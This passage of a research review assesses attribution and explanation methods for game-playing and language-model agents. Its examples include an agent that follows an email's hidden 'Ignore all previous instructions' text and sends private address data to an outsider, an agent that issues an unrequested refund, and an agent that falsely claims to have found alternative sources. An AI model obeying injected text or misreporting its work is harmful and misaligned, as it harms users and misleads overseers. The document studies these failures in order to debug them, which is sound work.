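Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that developers can't use the maps to detect an unknown signal. This seems too strong for three of the four methods, because the two classifiers' maps looked quite different (a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39). But a developer couldn't tell from the difference what was wrong, and seldom has a sound classifier to compare with. An accurate map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so part of the problem is the choice of images and not the attribution method.

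The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. People who received no warning about spurious signals and saw no explanation gave both the sound and the reliant classifier a median rating of 4. Unwarned people who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, gave the sound classifier a median of 4 and the reliant one a 3. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the reliant classifier. Warning people about possible spurious signals did not lower its rating further. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method that directly tests a named concept, such as "tag".

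*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. The disagreement arises partly because an explanation can contain a detectable sign of the problem that a person would not notice.

Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers and say that the results may not hold for other kinds of data. The false alarms they found probably also occur with agents that play from pixels, since these agents use similar networks and developers explain them with some of the same methods. Their finding about untagged images is less relevant because the opponent's paddle is on the screen in nearly every frame of Pong, while a tag appears on only some X-rays. A developer is therefore unlikely to look only at frames without the paddle. But a spurious input with a legitimate use, like the paddle, may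 be harder to recognize on an attribution map than a hospital tag. However, most students in the hint-pixel survey noticed the hint without being told about it, so prior knowledge of the spurious input is not always necessary.

### Agents with known differences in reward

Researchers can also create partial ground truth by training several agents in the same game with different rewards and checking whether explanations reveal the differences. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposed asking people to identify each agent's goal from a list. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) then ran this test with 100 people and four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing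 a life quickly.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Statement of its next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

For all four agents, the most common answer from people who saw SARFA maps was wrong. For example, they most often chose eating dots for the agent that tried to lose a life. Nearly all of the reward descriptions' advantage came from that agent, the only one that expected negative rewards. How well people said they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

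This shows that a map of one decision is a poor way to find out what an agent is trying to achieve, not that the SARFA maps were inaccurate. SARFA explains one action, and agents with different goals may take the same action because of the same ghost. The reward isn't a complete ground truth either, because an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward encourages, as the CoinRun agents did.

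Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used a language model in place of people and scored explanations against the agent's later actions. Their test, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses three policies for Crafter, an open-world game about gathering resources and making tools. One policy was trained to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, a system answers a question about one policy, such as why it is making a pickaxe and not a sword. An evaluating language model reads the answer and writes five predictions, each stating a change to the game's state and the action the policy will take after it. A program makes each change, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions.

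Kim and colleagues also built a system that tests its own explanations. It drafts an answer using Shapley values and other tools, splits the draft into claims, and tests uncertain claims by editing the state and running the policy. To test the claim that the policy is making a pickaxe to get iron, for example, the system might remove the iron and check whether the action changes. It then drops or rewrites claims that fail.

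| System | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model with no explanation tools | 0.14 |
| Draft based on the tools, without checking | 0.17 |
| Draft that the language model reconsiders without running tests | 0.18 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 |
| Draft with each uncertain claim tested on the policy | 0.46 |

A language model rated the unchecked drafts as highly as the tested ones for fluency and informativeness. The tools added little to what the model that wrote the drafts could guess about the game, and asking it to reconsider its draft did not help. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the tested version of a draft scored higher than a version of the same draft that the model had only reconsidered.

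This test has its own circularity, because the best system checks claims by editing states and the benchmark scores them the same way. If an explanation includes the claim that the policy changes its action when the iron disappears, the evaluator can turn that claim into an easy prediction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simple claims may lead to easier tests. They also did not give another system the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right tests. Still, an explanation that correctly predicts the policy's behavior in changed states is useful for debugging, however it was produced.

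The policies' unusual goals matter. On three common datasets about people, such as one on diabetes, a language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than the 0.70 of the system that tested its claims, apparently because the language model could often guess what a sensible classifier would do. After the researchers removed each classifier's most important input and retrained it, the language model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text, while the other system scored 0.71. A test of explanations should therefore include agents that do not behave as an informed observer would expect.

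### Preserving the reward instead of the action

Most of these tests treat an input as important if it changes the agent's action or value estimates. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward is a better standard because training maximizes it. Moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid an oncoming car equally well, so an input that only shifts the action from one to the other is unimportant for the task. Two agents may also move right for different reasons, one to catch a ball and the other to dodge one, and a method based only on the action could give both the same explanation.

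Their method trains a network to draw a mask m over the frame. The agent chooses its usual action a from the full frame and a possibly different action ã from the masked one. The mask network learns to maximize

−[R(s,a) − R(s,ã)]² − α‖m‖₁

where R is the reward from the environment, ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask and α sets how strongly the method favors small masks. The result is a small set of regions that is enough to earn the same reward.

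The researchers tested it in Duckietown, a driving simulator where the agent should stay on the right side of a lane. A mask that preserved the action highlighted the white lines on both sides and the yellow line in the middle, while a mask that preserved the reward usually highlighted only the white line on the right. Erasing the yellow line from the road hardly changed the agent's return, erasing the left line reduced it slightly, and erasing the right line reduced it sharply.

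Yang and colleagues then trained an agent on a road without the yellow line, and the action-preserving mask still highlighted the line. They take this as further proof that such attention is redundant, since the line could not have played a part in what the agent learned. But the mask may have correctly shown that the line affected the steering, because a network can respond to something it never saw in training, and this one had no chance to learn to ignore a yellow line. In another of their experiments, the agent's actions on masked frames matched its usual actions less well without the yellow line and better with two extra ones, which suggests that the line affected the exact action.

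Preserving the reward shows what the agent needs to perform well under present conditions, while preserving the action shows what affects its behavior. Preserving the action therefore matters for finding spurious inputs, even when the reward stays the same. For example, a yellow line that shifts the steering harmlessly on the training road could shift it dangerously on a road where the line is painted in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues accept that preserving the action helps people predict what the agent will do, and suggest using both standards. Their main experiments also match only the next step's reward, so they could miss an input that affects the reward later. A version that matched ten steps highlighted parts of the lines farther ahead.

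### What the impossibility theorem rules out

All these tests can show that a method fails in particular cases. Developers often ask whether a model's output depends on an input near that input's current value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods cannot, in general, answer this question reliably.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

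- The method is complete, meaning that it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output for the replacement values as the starting point.
- The method is linear. If a model just adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input varies continuously, and some replacement values lie outside the range of nearby values in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way nearby and follow simple straight-line functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

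Integrated gradients and the common form of Shapley values, which uses the marginal rule, are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. When inputs are correlated, the theorem does not apply to the conditional rule, but only because that rule can credit inputs the model doesn't use. The conditional rule is therefore no better suited to the question.

Suppose a model uses only one input, with a current value of 0 and a replacement value of 1. A complete and linear method must give that input a score equal to the output at 0 minus the output at 1. We want to know whether changing the input by up to 0.1 affects the output.

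| Model | Output when the input goes from 0 to 0.1 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Stays at 0 | −5 | 5 |

Models A and B get the same attribution score, although only B depends on the input near the point being explained. Models A and C behave identically near that point but get different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behavior near the point and any score, some model has both.

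It follows that no rule for reading the scores can be reliable. Let the sensitivity be the chance of correctly reporting a dependence, and the specificity the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and reports a dependence 70% of the time already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The same result holds for deciding whether raising an input would increase or decrease the output.

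The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still work well on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of them. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the models was an agent, though the image networks were similar in kind to those of Atari agents.

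The theorem doesn't cover gradients, blur maps, SARFA or trained masks. A gradient is always reliable for small enough changes, but the theorem doesn't show that the others are reliable. The theorem also doesn't apply to an input with only two values, like the arrow beside the cart's road. Such an input can only change to its other value, which is also the replacement, so the effects of nearby and distant changes can't be mixed up. Knowing more about the model can also help. For example, most methods describe a linear model correctly.

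*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, no full ranking of them can be both faithful and stable, because equally good models can rely on different inputs. If one training run produces a cart that relies on the arrow and the next produces one that relies on the target, a faithful ranking has to change between them. This matters less to a developer who is debugging one trained agent and does not need the explanation to hold for the next one.

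### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that we can answer the question in their theorem without an attribution, by changing the input and watching the output. Suppose the output changes at most L times as fast as the input. To find out whether changes of up to δ in one input can move the output by ε, a program tries n random values in that range and reports a dependence if the output moves enough at any of them. It never reports a dependence that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability

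1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and testing five values gives a 92% chance of detection (1 − 0.6⁵). Testing ten pixels together, such as those of a watermark, takes about 20,000 runs of the model for a chance of over 90%, about as many runs as making 80 blur maps. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 20 pixels would take about 200 million.

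A developer can often avoid this work by testing only whether the policy depends on a particular input. Flipping the arrow beside the cart's road takes one extra run per state, and moving the opponent's paddle in Pong takes little more. These tests don't require a theory of what an attribution score means, and they show how the policy behaves in the states tested, though not in others. The developer also has to think of changing the arrow or the paddle in the first place. An attribution can suggest which inputs to try even when it is too unreliable to settle the question, but if it leaves out the spurious input, the developer may never test it.

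## Language-model agents: tracing tool calls to parts of the context

An Atari agent chooses among a handful of joystick moves based on a few frames, while a language-model agent generates text based on its context, a text that may run to thousands of words. The context usually contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, memories from earlier sessions, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's reasoning so far. The agent acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of text that makes a program search the web, run code or issue a refund.

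The model writes a call one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The log-probability of a call a in a context H is therefore a sum over the call's tokens:

log p(a | H) = Σ_k log p(token k | H, the tokens of a before k)

Attribution methods for these agents usually explain this sum. Text inputs are easier to perturb than images, because a program can delete a sentence and leave the rest readable.

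A tool call is often only a step towards an answer. An agent may search the web for help with a sum, ignore the results and still work the sum out correctly. A test that scores only final answers won't detect the needless search.

### A label that sets off web searches

*Spurious Tool Use* shows how an agent can learn to make such calls. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 questions, half of them factual questions that a web search helps to answer and half mathematics problems suited to Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions, such as a label reading "Source: WEB_INDEX_742". The label does not affect whether a question needs a search, but in training it appeared only on questions that usually did.

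The researchers then asked the agent each test question twice, first without the cue and then with it. The questions were mathematics problems, which don't need a web search. Some came from the training source, DeepMath, and others from GSM8K, an easier collection that the agent had not trained on. The table shows each figure without the cue and then with it.

| Cue | GSM8K: searches | GSM8K: accuracy | DeepMath: searches | DeepMath: accuracy |
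|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| Tag reading "REFERENCE" | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |

When the web-index label was present, it caused about 98% of the agent's searches on GSM8K (39.2 of 40.1 points). But accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

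The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points. Needless searches can't account for the whole drop, because they rose by only 9.5 points. Part of the drop on DeepMath also seems to come from the instruction itself, because it lowered the accuracy of an agent trained without cues by 5.2 points there.

An imperfect correlation was enough to cause extra searches. When 80% of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, the instruction still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

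This study compared paired inputs and did not use attribution. The researchers intervened by changing only the cue, so the result is strong evidence that it caused the searches. They knew which cue to change because they had planted it. An attribution for one needless search might point a developer to the label, though the study did not test this.

### Why the code tool was different

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding cues that suggest code, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to all the mathematics problems. These cues had little effect on how often the agent ran Python on factual questions.

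Their explanation is that the agent had learned to use search well but not Python. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. An agent may learn to associate a cue with a tool only when using that tool reliably brings a reward.

The code cues might also have been weaker for some other reason, so the researchers swapped the two sets of cues. The table gives the range of changes in tool use, in percentage points, when they added a cue to questions that did not need the tool.

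| Task that had the cue in training | Cue suggests that task's tool | Cue suggests the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, using search (learned well) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Mathematics, using Python (learned poorly) | −0.3 to +5.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |

The effect was large only when the agent had learned the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool. Agents trained without any cue also showed rises of up to 5.3 points, so the rises in the bottom row are not evidence of a learned shortcut.

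The results fit the researchers' explanation, but the two tasks differ in more than how well the agent learned them. A better test would be to train the agent until it mastered the mathematics problems, then see whether the code cues began to work. Until someone does this, it remains a conjecture that agents become more prone to such shortcuts as they improve.

Changing the reward removed the problem. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary for the question, and the agent lost 0.5 points of reward for each unnecessary call. The search rate on mathematics problems then fell to between 0% and 0.3%, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not drop. The paper reports these accuracies only for mathematics, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

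### Revealing the context one component at a time

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use attribution to explain tool calls that lead to no obvious failure. In their opening example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent immediately issues a refund nobody requested. The customer may be pleased and the log contains no error, but the agent issued the refund because of a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

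Their method divides the context into components, such as a message, a memory or a tool result, and reveals them to the model in their original order. After each component, it calculates the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. The component's score is the gain:

g_i = log p(a | C₁, …, C_i) − log p(a | C₁, …, C_i−1)

With invented numbers, the refund might look like this:

| Component revealed | Log-probability of the refund | Gain |
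|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | −9 | |
| Customer's question | −8.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory of highly rated refunds | −2 | 6.5 |
| Shipment status from a tool | −1.9 | 0.1 |

The memory raises the probability of a refund from about 0.0002 to 0.14, a factor of e^6.5, or roughly 665. The shipment status makes almost no difference.

The gain depends on the order of the components, which matters when the context repeats a fact. Suppose the tool result also mentions the high ratings, and either mention is enough to raise the log-probability from −8.5 to −2. The memory comes first, so it gets the full 6.5 and the tool result gets zero. If a developer deleted the memory because of its high gain, the agent would still issue the refund. If the tool result had come first, it would have gotten the full 6.5 instead. A Shapley value would average over both orders and give each mention 3.25.

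The component with the largest gain may also be something the agent wrote earlier. In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, a fitness assistant recommended gentle exercises to a user with a knee injury, and the most influential component was the assistant's previous reply. To find out what led to that reply, a developer would have to repeat the analysis on it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent that issues a refund after reading an injected instruction. Blaming the step that called the refund tool is a mistake, because the agent decided on the refund one step earlier. The paper proposes changing individual steps and checking whether the outcome changes.

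### Scoring single sentences

Once Qian and colleagues have found an influential component, they score its sentences in two ways. If H is the context up to and including that component, and s is one sentence in it, then

- Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)
- Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | H)

Drop measures how much the action depends on the sentence, and Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself. The final score is their sum, in which log p(a | H) cancels out:

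score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | H without s)

The score therefore compares the action's log-probability given only the sentence with its log-probability given everything else. Suppose the log-probability of the refund is −2 with the whole context, −7 without the sentence about high ratings and −4 with only that sentence. Then Drop is 5, Hold is −2 and the score, their sum, is 3.

Adding Hold helps rank a sentence that appears twice above irrelevant ones. Deleting one copy leaves the log-probability at −2, so Drop is zero, as it would be for an irrelevant sentence. But keeping only the repeated sentence gives −4, for a score of −2, while keeping only an irrelevant sentence might give −12, for a score of −10.

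### Eight test cases

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight transcripts. They designed seven of them, and the other came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to run the agents and to calculate the attributions. The agent behaved properly in four of the transcripts.

In another case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In a different case, an agent read an email containing hidden instructions and sent private address data to an outsider. The highest-scoring text in the email began "Ignore all previous instructions". In the GAIA case, the agent wrongly answered "Belarus" after writing that it still hadn't found the answer. The method traced the wrong answer to a search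 result about Belarusian history.

Five people marked the sentences most likely to have led to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The combined score ranked one of these sentences first 93.75% of the time. Deleting one sentence at a time did so 81.25% of the time, as did ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of many random deletions. These percentages equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may come from only two components.

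Like the chess test of SARFA, the comparison measures agreement with people, not fidelity, and the researchers designed most of the cases around a cause that a reader could recognize. They could have tested the chair diagnosis more directly by removing the laptop story and checking whether the agent still recommended the chair.

### One action can have several reasons

An agent cancels a flight by calling a tool with a reservation number. It chose the cancellation tool because the airline's policy allowed the cancellation and the customer had confirmed, but it got the number from the customer's first message. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that the question "Why did the agent do that?" is incomplete. The log-probability of the call sums the log-probabilities of the tokens for the tool's name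 and for the number, so an attribution of the whole call mixes the explanation for the choice of tool with the explanation for the number.

Liu and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier ones that look for a single main cause. One example is *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark labels one primary component for each action, along with a chain of steps where one applies. Liu and colleagues instead give the attribution method a question about the action. The method must find the step that first supplied the answer and the later steps that carried it forward.

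The benchmark has 1,396 questions about simulated agents, most of them in customer service. The questions cover which policy an action followed, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what caused unsafe behavior. A language model drafted the answers and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible, so even a specific question may have more than one reasonable answer.

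Liu and colleagues' method uses three small language models to analyze the transcript, because developers often can't access the internals of the model that acted. Each one compares the agent's action with an alternative that depends on the question. For a question about a reservation number, for example, the alternative is an action that doesn't commit to that number. The method takes the gradient of each model's preference between the two actions with respect to each token, then gives more weight to tokens related to the question. If the three models rank different steps first, a slightly larger model picks from their top candidates.

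The full system found the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that simply read the transcript. The confidence intervals overlap, and the average hides large differences between types of question:

| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy did the action follow? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
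| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What caused the unsafe behavior? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

A test on 40 transcripts supports the claim that different questions need different attributions. The researchers changed only the question, keeping the transcript and action fixed. They scored each ranking of the steps by the reciprocal of the correct step's position, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. The average was 0.67 with the original question. It fell to 0.36 when they asked about another aspect of the action but still scored the rankings against the original answer. The new rankings averaged 0.70 when scored against the answer to the new question.

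Liu and colleagues also tested Qian and colleagues' gain method. With the three small models, it ranked the correct source first for 25.9%, 0.1% and 6.5% of questions. This test was harder than the original because the method did not receive the question and the small models had not produced the actions. With the model that scored 0.1%, the method ranked the correct source in the top three for 41.9% of questions, which suggests that some uninformative step regularly came first.

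### Where a value came from and where the agent read it

Liu and colleagues' system did worst on questions about where a value came from. In 73.3% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the value instead of its origin. For example, an agent looked up a customer's ZIP code in an old order, used it to change the address on another order, and then used it to update the customer's account. The system named the address change as the source of the ZIP code in the account update, but the correct answer was the lookup.

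The ZIP code first entered the transcript through the lookup. But the agent may have copied it from the more recent step, in which case a faithful attribution of the agent's computation would give that step more weight. Liu and colleagues say that their attributions describe the visible history of an action, not the causes inside the model that acted. That history is enough to check whether a value came from a legitimate source, but not to establish which mention the agent relied on. To find out, a developer could change one mention at a time and see which value the agent used.

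### Comparing stated reasons with measured influence

Language-model agents often give reasons for what they do, and an attribution can contradict those reasons. In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, an agent failed to find a report, claimed to have found "alternative sources" and still wrote a training manual based on the report. The attribution traced the manual to the user's request, which had already described the report's findings.

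When an agent writes its reasons before it acts, they become part of the context, so researchers can edit them and see whether the action changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models that read camera images, write a short explanation and then output a path for a car. They measured how far each edit moved the path, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. The results for two of the models on the same set of driving scenes were:

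| Measure | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Path ends on the stated side, left or right | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) |
| Effect of changing what the reasons mean | 1% to 10% of blanking the cameras | 14% to 19% |
| Effect of deleting the reasons | 26% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's stated reasons usually matched its path, but changing their meaning had less effect than deleting them. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the meaning of its reasons, but its stated direction matched its path no more often than chance. This result may exaggerate the mismatch, because Alpamayo-1.5 often describes a slight nudge around an obstacle, and a bend in the road could easily put the end of the path on the opposite side from the nudge.

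In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that agreement between a model's stated reasons and its actions is a poor guide to whether the reasons influence the actions. ORION, another driving model, had the best overall match between what it wrote and how it changed speed. One of its explanations for braking, inserted at other moments, shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.44 meters. The same words shuffled shortened it by 0.43 meters, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 meters, so the text's influence apparently did not depend on its meaning.

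Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning in these tests. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 meters less in 5.9 seconds. With inserted text saying that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials, although it always stopped without that text. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo-1.5, which probably made it rely more on the text than it would on real roads.

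The shuffled-word result is also a reason for caution about sentence-level attribution. Deleting a sentence can change an action because the sentence's meaning mattered or because the model reacts to some other feature of the text, and Qian and colleagues' Drop score does not distinguish the two. A developer could check by first paraphrasing the sentence and then reversing its meaning. If only the meaning matters, the paraphrase should leave the action unchanged.

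An agent's stated reasons can strongly influence what it does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a robot model corrupted instructions but replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instructions. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

It is easier to check that a model's stated reasons are consistent with the scene and its action than to edit them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving model to pass such checks, but they point out that a model can write consistent reasons and still choose its action some other way. They then added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 images. The new model's reasons and path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper describes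 this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes.

An agent's stated reasons can also help people or other models predict what it will do, whether or not those reasons caused its action. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers generally improved predictions of their behavior in other cases. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from small ones, led every model that used them to the wrong prediction.
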